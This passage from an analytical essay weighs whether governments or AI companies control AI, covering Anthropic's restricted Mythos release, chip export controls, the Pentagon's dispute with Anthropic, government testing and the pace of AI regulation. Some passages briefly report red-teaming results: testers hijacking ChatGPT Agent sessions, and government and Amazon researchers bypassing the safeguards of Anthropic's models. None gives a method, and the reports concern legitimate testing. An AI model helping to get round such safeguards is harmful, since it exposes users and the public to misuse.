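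Anthropic held the model back at its own discretion. No law required it to, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The choice also determined who could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare and communications. A public authority might have started with hospitals and water utilities. But starting with software makers was reasonable, because repairing a flaw in an operating system protects every hospital that installs the update.

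US officials knew about the model by early April at the latest. Government organizations had tested it for Anthropic before the announcement, and the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants. On April 21, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview despite the briefing, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

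CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), and the White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model. Anthropic may not deserve all the blame for the delay, since the agency had lost more than a third of its staff and other federal officials were negotiating access for civilian agencies.

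Britain's AI Security Institute did get access to the model and could check some of the company's claims itself. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the testers thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not measure how the model would do against a well-protected target. Still, with good testers and access the company gave voluntarily, the British government learned a great deal within weeks.

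The European Union did not have access to Anthropic's model and could not yet compel the company to provide it. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that talks between Anthropic and the EU's AI Office had produced no access by early May. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure to get access if needed. Even if Anthropic agreed, EU access would probably require US approval, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by the Miami Herald.

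By then the White House had begun to influence the decision. At the end of April, it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, beyond the first 50. Officials worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The worry about misuse had some basis, since a group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. Anthropic disputed the concern about computing power, telling Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that compute was "not a constraint."

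Five weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that the EU's cybersecurity agency would be the first EU body with access. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks before the expansion. It did not say whether officials had dropped their objection, changed the list or only delayed it. Anthropic clearly controlled the first release, but the second looks more like a negotiated decision.

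The table shows what public authorities could have required.

| Authority | What it could require | What it could not require |
|---|---|---|
| California | A published safety framework and a public report on the model | A different choice of partners |
| US federal government | An end to foreign access, through export controls | Safety tests before release |
| Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | Access for its testing institute |
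| European Union before August 2 | Nothing enforceable by the AI Office, although the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models already applied | Documents or access for testing |
| European Union since August 2 | Information, access for testing, safety measures and, in serious cases, withdrawal | Access for European companies that want to use the model |

The EU's new powers include fining a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). However, the Act covers models on the EU market, and a developer that gives a model to a few chosen partners may argue that the model is not on that market. Most of the powers in the table also let officials inspect or stop something, so they would not have helped a Dutch water utility that wanted to check its own software with Mythos Preview. In the United States,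 the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', but no court has decided how far it applies to access to an AI model.

### Default power

The Mythos case illustrates the power AI developers have by default. Where no rule exists, a developer's choice stands unless somebody overrides it, so the developer does not have to defeat or even persuade a government. The choice stands whether the legislature is divided, the agency is understaffed, or the government approves of it.

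The size of this power depends on how costly it is to intervene. Let h be the extra harm that officials expect from the developer's choice, compared with the choice they would have made, and let K be what intervening costs them in staff time, lawsuits and political trouble. They will act only if

h > K

Suppose officials would have stopped at 50 partners and think each additional partner adds $1 million of expected damage. If intervening costs them the equivalent of $80 million, the developer can add 80 more partners before they seriously object. If a clear statute lowers that cost to $10 million, the developer can add only ten. The statute reduces the developer's freedom by seven-eighths, even if officials never have to use it.

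Officials also can't respond to a choice they don't know about, however large h is. Default power is therefore greatest inside the company, where staff can use a model for weeks before any release. California requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That gives officials some information, but six weeks of internal use could fall entirely between two summaries.

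A government can also lower K by showing it is willing to act. After the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, without being ordered to. This reduced default power even though Congress had passed no law.

A licensing law would require AI companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. Bremmer and Suleyman suggested something similar when they wrote that developers should have to prove their systems safe above some reasonable threshold. Licensing would change the pacing problem, because a slow regulator would delay releases instead of leaving companies free to proceed without rules. It would also delay useful models, which is its main drawback.

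The US executive order of June 2 did not change the default, because its 30-day early access is voluntary. The White House had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials pulled an earlier version at the last minute, when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing. The final order allows developers to work with the government to choose which trusted partners get a model early, but does not require them to (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

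Anthropic also decides which security professionals can use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks on hacking-related requests. Since October, they have been able to apply for one of three levels of this access.

### How freely companies choose

A company that owns the chips and employs the researchers can still have little choice, because competitors and investors limit what it can do. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Anthropic could delay the spread of these abilities by holding back its own model, but could not prevent it.

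Anthropic's conduct that month is consistent with this kind of pressure. On June 2 it wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards," which no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built. By June 12 its Fable 5 model, which Axios described as Mythos-class, was public. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and British governments and others. It called them substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but expected that someone would eventually find a way to bypass them broadly. The company may have finished work that was nearly done on June 2. But a developer with no rivals would have had less reason to launch before its safeguards met the standard it had described.

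Investors add to the pressure. The Next Web linked Anthropic's plans to raise money, at a reported valuation of $900 billion, partly to the cost of running Mythos at scale. Larger companies face this pressure too. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), from the same outlet, reports that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Such a company needs its new data centers to earn money soon, which makes a long delay for safety harder to justify to shareholders.

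Even so, Anthropic kept a very marketable model from the public in April, so competitive pressure leaves companies some choice. Where it leaves none, governments do not automatically gain the control that companies lose. If five developers each feel forced to release models quickly because the other four will, no single company or government is steering. The objection therefore counts against the idea that executives can steer AI however they like, but it does much less to show that governments are in charge. A developer that would prefer to slow down may need a government to restrain its competitors.

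### Rivals with different aims

The technopolar thesis also treats companies as a group, although they compete for the same customers and often for the same officials. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models as it wished, other frontier developers signed new agreements with the Pentagon. A government that can buy from several companies depends less on any one company's conditions.

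Europe had a similar experience. In May, while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could also find security flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. About three weeks later, Anthropic agreed to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access. OpenAI's offer may have hurried Anthropic, but the Commission's pressure and the powers it was due to gain in August could equally explain the timing.

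Rivals and partners can also give officials information that a developer would rather present itself. The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was a partner in Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but a senior official told FOX Business that the company's response to the problems had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials learned of the possible weakness from a company with the skill to find it, a skill that governments are said to lack.

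These divisions give governments more options than the thesis implies, but the options still come from companies. In May the Commission could accept OpenAI's offer, keep pressing Anthropic or do both. It had no comparable European model to turn to, and it could not yet require either company to hand over a model for testing.

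## The case that governments keep the stronger hand

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have built its models without some government's permission, though both could bargain with the European Commission over access to those models. A frontier developer needs land for data centers, a connection to the power grid, courts that enforce its contracts, and chips shipped across several borders. People who expect governments to keep the stronger hand start from this dependence. Officials who control something a company cannot replace can attach conditions to it, even if they understand little about AI.

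Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, answered Bremmer's technopolar essay within weeks in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He thought national governments were more likely to prevail because the number of independent countries has grown steadily since 1945. He argued that national and ethnic groups keep wanting the security and autonomy that only self-government gives them. This is a good reason to expect countries to outlast any AI company, but a weaker reason to expect them to direct AI, since a government can last for centuries without much influence over a particular technology.

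In *A Reckoning for Big Tech?* (2021), the law professor Anu Bradford called reining in technology companies one of the few ideas that world leaders could agree on. Her book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes an American model of governing technology that trusts markets, a Chinese one that serves the state, and a European one built on individual rights. She thinks the American model has been losing support, even in the United States. Governments fight "vertical" battles with companies and "horizontal" battles with each other. But the horizontal battles can help companies, because when the US government defends a US company against European rules, the company may escape a regulator it could not have beaten alone.

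In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a government can gain power over companies far outside its territory. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut someone off. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under US and European pressure. AI has similar hubs in Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The United States has no direct authority over ASML, which is Dutch, but US pressure helped persuade the Dutch government to stop the company from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

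### Chips

US export controls work through licenses, which the Commerce Department grants or refuses. They apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because the rules also cover foreign products that depend on US software or equipment, as nearly all advanced chips do.

US controls on AI chip exports to China began in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that had slower connections to other chips and could be sold in China without a license. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 a year later. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the model behind its 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 H800s, so the first rule did not prevent Chinese companies from training strong models. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

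In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls. Officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip, case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The seller had to show that US customers would still have enough chips, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. Because the chips had to enter the US for testing, the government could also collect a 25% import tariff, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. The US Constitution allows taxes on imports but forbids them on exports.

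US approval of Nvidia's H200 exports to China led to few sales. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing also required import licenses. In August it let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could buy reportedly up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia and its two customers are among the world's richest companies, yet they had to wait for both governments before they could trade.

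Renting chips was easier, because a chip in a Malaysian data center never enters China but a Chinese company can use it over the internet. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule, which left the rules for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries unclear for almost a year (The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified on May 31 that chip sales to these subsidiaries needed licenses, but it let genuine data center operators keep using chips they had already installed.

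The department went much further on November 16. Companies now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and data centers elsewhere will find it harder to serve Chinese customers, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026). The rule took effect immediately, and public comments will follow. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is very unusual. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had resisted acting for months. Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

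A day after the new rule, Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s in China, although it still had US approval. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang, who had brokered the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned the week before (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia made the decision itself, but under heavy political pressure. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought the matter was settled, and said within days that older chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

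Congress wanted its own say. In July lawmakers had moved to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). All three are in the final text that a senior House Republican released on December 8:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months |
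| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips, to catch smugglers |
| MATCH Act | Push allied governments to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment |

The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. A former White House official told them that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act but that it still had force. The House had yet to vote when the article was published.

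A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, supported by the White House, that removed a similar measure from the defense bill. Lawmakers' attitudes hardened after Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, became public. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, which the company denies (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

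The chip controls have a mixed record. They made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but some restricted chips still reached China, and the US government repeatedly changed its policy. The controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to develop its own chips, which could eventually make them ineffective. Farrell and Newman warn that companies and governments start building ways around a hub once someone has used it against them.

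### Contracts and security powers

A government can also set conditions as a customer. In the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, two courts have given different answers about how far those conditions can reach.

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

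On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The judge later noted that these threats were inconsistent, because using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

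Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that officials had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them, and that they had not given it a hearing first. Anthropic had no back door into the military's copies of Claude, and its restrictions existed only in the contract. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

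In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2-1 for the department on September 25, under a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version and that the military could not keep using an old one forever. It concluded that the department could therefore treat the company's influence over the model as a risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not openly stated restrictions. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

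The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other agencies may still use Claude, as may defense contractors in their other business. MeriTalk described a similar position in April.

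The department dropped Anthropic without getting the terms it wanted. Its most damaging threat was the order to all contractors, because Anthropic could lose far more revenue by losing commercial customers than by losing one $200 million agreement. Lin found that order illegal. The government also still wanted the company's technology. Lin noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos even as they defended the label in court.

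In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer defended the government's side. He argued that a company may decline military business, but it cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed to label Anthropic a security risk. The label may affect Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself, because they have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and that effect would not appear in any court record.

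### Land and electricity

A data center needs planning permission, usually an air permit for its generators, and above all a grid connection. Governments, often local ones, control most of these. In Ireland, data centers' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and the state-owned grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, lets the grid operator order very large new users to cut their consumption in an emergency, a power officials can use on AI data centers without understanding AI.

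Permitting powers are weak when a company can build first and apply later. Elon Musk's xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024, arguing that temporary turbines did not need an air permit. The county health department approved a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, after xAI had already trained Grok 3 at the site and released it.

A company can also move a project elsewhere when a city rejects it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data center called Project Blue after residents objected to the water it would use. The vote led the developer to switch to air cooling and pursue the project outside the city, without the city's water, but it had no effect on what any AI model would do.

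Many governments don't want to slow data center construction. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. If one jurisdiction demands safety measures in return for power and its neighbor offers power without them, the neighbor will probably get the data center. Governments have more bargaining power when grid capacity is scarce everywhere, because developers then have fewer places to go.

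### Public testing

Government testing measures more directly what a model can do. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work mostly by agreement with developers. A developer provides access, government testers attack the model or measure its abilities, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

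Government testing sometimes leads companies to fix serious flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That same month, Anthropic reported that it had restructured its safeguards, rather than just patching them, after government testers found a general way around them.

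In these cases officials changed the product itself, whereas export licenses and permits rarely do. But the companies had good reason to fix flaws that would embarrass them. Persuading a company to delay a profitable launch would be harder, and neither institute can order a delay.

Access to models has also been unreliable. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, although the government thought they had promised to do so at its AI summit five months earlier. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google in 2025 of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

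Testing is much more powerful when combined with export controls. The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, could base an export control order on CAISSI's findings, much as it acted against Fable 5 after Amazon's report. But developers may share less with testers if they think an accurate result could lead to an order the same night.

### China

China is the strongest counterexample to the view that companies will steer AI. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing ever, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores, days after the company listed in New York. Neither company could do much to resist, though both had hundreds of millions of users.

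China's party-state directs how AI is built and used, as well as blocking some activities. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, which took months to write, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values," and developers of influential services must pass a security assessment. A national plan from August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

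The H200 import licenses are better evidence than any of these plans because they went against what the companies wanted. ByteDance and Tencent were ready to pay for a better chip, but Beijing kept them from getting most of the supply in China, to build a domestic chip industry. No US developer has had to accept an inferior chip for industrial policy.

Even so, DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, grew out of a hedge fund rather than a government plan. It had its own money and chips, and chose its own research. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a meeting on January 20, 2025, but DeepSeek had already built its R1 model, which it released that day. DeepSeek also decided to publish its weights, and many Chinese rivals then did the same.

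Chinese officials have had less success when they tried to influence engineering decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. China's companies therefore still direct research and product design, within limits that officials can tighten whenever they like. That is more control than most governments have, and it refutes the idea that AI companies naturally escape political control.

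### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. The seven largest, including Nvidia, Apple, Meta and Alphabet, suffered a historic loss. One reading is that investors, who have money at stake, expect the new Congress to restrict AI or its data centers and think the restrictions will cost a great deal.

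The size of the fall makes this hard to believe as the whole explanation. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so an election moves them only to the extent that it is a surprise. If investors gave the result a probability p beforehand, and it makes the companies worth L less than the alternative would have, prices should fall by

(1 − p) × L

If investors had thought a Democratic Congress was 50% likely, a $2.5 trillion fall would mean that they expect it to cost these companies $5 trillion. If they had put the chance at 80%, the figure would be $12.5 trillion. That is implausible when the president can veto the bills Congress passes.

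The fall in share prices has other possible explanations. Fortune had reported fears over AI spending in October, before the election, and once nervous investors begin to sell, others follow. Democrats might also raise corporate taxes or support stricter antitrust enforcement, which would reduce profits without changing AI much. Apple's shares also fell, which fits these explanations better than fear of AI rules, because Apple is not a leading developer of frontier models. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to check whether shares fell further in companies with the most to lose from AI legislation than in equally expensive companies that have little to do with AI. The fall by itself is weak evidence that investors feared AI rules, though it does count against the view that they think elections are irrelevant to these companies.

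### Where AI is built and what it becomes

Someone could accept nearly everything above and still expect companies to steer AI. Governments use export controls to limit who may buy chips, procurement to choose which models the military uses, and permits to control where data centers are built, but none of these powers determines what developers train their models to do. Claude's two restrictions on military use, for example, did not change after the Pentagon applied its label.

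This objection is largely right about permits and mostly right about procurement. It is less convincing about chips, because the amount of compute affects what a developer can build. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow connections, and their methods made training cheaper. US officials had influenced the technology, but in a direction they did not choose and would hardly have wanted. Steering requires an effect that officials intend, so the early chip controls only partly succeeded.

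Governments have a more direct say in two places. Government testers have caused OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards, and Chinese content rules determine what chatbots will discuss with hundreds of millions of people. To gain similar influence, the US government would need powers it has not yet used, such as requiring tests before release. The chip controls show that it could enforce such a requirement, because a developer that refused could lose its hardware.

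### Power that governments do not use

A government that fails to act may lack the power to do so, or it may have the power and not use it. The two look the same from outside, but only a lack of power supports the claim that companies are stronger. If officials later take the same action without a new law, the government probably had the power all along.

| Action | Did the government have the power? | What it did |
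|---|---|---|
| Stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad | Yes, under existing law | Waited until November 2026 |
| Keep H200 chips out of China | Yes | Allowed licensed sales from January 2026 |
| Catch smuggled chips | Only partly, because it cannot see where most chips go after a sale | Investigated some sellers |
| Make Anthropic drop its last two restrictions | Unknown, because no court has ruled on using the Defense Production Act this way | Threatened to use the act, then applied the label |
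| Bar contractors from all business with Anthropic | No, according to the California court | Tried anyway |
| Test every frontier model in Britain before release | Not yet, but Parliament could require it | Relied on voluntary access |

The rental rule passes the test most clearly. The Commerce Department needed no new statute, and the rule took effect the day officials issued it. Bessent's department had wanted action for months, but Commerce had not. The delay therefore came from a disagreement inside the administration and is not evidence that technology had outrun the law.

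But governments do not always choose freely when they leave a power unused. Huang had personally lobbied Trump for looser controls, and if that is why officials left the rental gap open, then Nvidia was steering US policy through persuasion, which a list of the government's legal powers would not show. That influence proved fragile, since it depended on one executive's standing in Washington, and Congress took up the chip measures again within a year of dropping the last one.

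## How long AI rules have taken in practice

Most AI rules take much longer to start applying than the November rule on renting chips, and their dates are a fairly direct test of the pacing argument. The table counts from the day of the first published draft or the bill's introduction. A rule counts as adopted once it has its last signature or, in China, once officials publish the final text.

| Rule | First draft | Adopted | First duties | Later delay | Months from draft to adoption | Months from draft to duties |
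|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | None | 38 | 45 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | None | 38 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 16 months | 38 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 12 months | 38 | 87 |
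| EU amendment of the AI Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | None | 8 | 12 |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | None | 3 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | 9 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | 20 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 9 months | 9 | 22 |
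| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | None | 11 | 11 |
| US Congress: frontier AI | September 2023 | Not adopted | None | None | 39 so far | 39 so far |

Counting from a rule's first draft understates regulatory lag, which begins with the technical change that calls for the rule. For chatbots, that change was arguably the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. China's duties began eight and a half months after the launch, the EU's duties for general-purpose models after 32 months, and California's after 37 months. New York's will begin after 49 months. Congress has passed no law on frontier models in the 48 months since the launch.

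Passing an AI law often takes less time than the steps that follow. The EU took 38 months to adopt the AI Act, and companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, then got more than 41 months to comply. New York's RAISE Act will apply 22 months after its introduction, and the legislature used only about three of those months. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six months to sign it, and companies then have a further year before it applies.

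### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It added no requirements for most other AI.

EU governments had discussed general-purpose AI in their drafts since late 2021, and the position they adopted on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, already covered it. But they left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk duties would apply to such systems. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament wrote separate duties for the underlying models, and negotiators agreed on a version of them in December 2023. The common claim that ChatGPT forced lawmakers to add general-purpose models at the last minute is therefore only partly right. The EU took about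 a year after the launch to decide what to require of chatbot developers. Final votes, translation and time for companies to prepare took another 20 months.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, eight bans have applied since February 2025, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but legislators postponed them less than a week before that date.

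Missing technical standards were a large part of the reason. Under the Act, a company that sells high-risk AI has to manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for that level. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details. A company that follows their published standard gets a "presumption of conformity," which means authorities treat it as compliant unless they have evidence that it isn't. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to defend its interpretation.

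The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and are still working on the others. Legislators had needed less time for the whole Act, although people who want to leave technical detail to expert bodies usually expect those bodies to be faster. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It refers developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following standards does.

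In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union legislators postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI. They cited late standards and guidance, and national governments' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Industry groups had also lobbied for a delay. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices has until August 2, 2028. EU governments also got an extra year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

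The Commission first proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems apply six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, which companies can plan around. Fixed dates also prevent standards bodies, where company engineers do much of the writing, from influencing when the law starts. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027 that they faced in 2026.

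The delay may also extend past the new dates for some systems. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a good reason to launch it in November 2027. How much this matters will depend on what authorities count as a significant change, because AI vendors update their products often.

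Few people were satisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Liberal and right-wing groups in Parliament also wanted more simplification, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail."

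The EU amended its AI Act quickly, though the amendment mostly postponed duties. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Cypriot minister said this showed that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed."

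The one real exception was a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, got it to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. The Commission's November draft had not dealt with such images, and legislators added the ban. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. The same institutions, using the same procedure, can therefore put a new AI duty into force in less than a year.

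### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of its generative AI measures on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. It published the final text with six other agencies on July 13, and the measures took effect on August 15. The process took about four months from draft to effect, which matches the figure usually given.

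Four months is fast even for China. The same regulator needed six months for its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and about 11 months for its rules on deepfakes. Its rules on labeling AI-generated content took almost 12 months and took effect in September 2025.

All of these are administrative measures under existing statutes, so they are more comparable to a US agency rule or executive order than to the AI Act. One of those statutes, the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, took about 23 months to go from a published draft to its first duties taking effect, as long as California took from SB 1047 to SB 53. The Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025.

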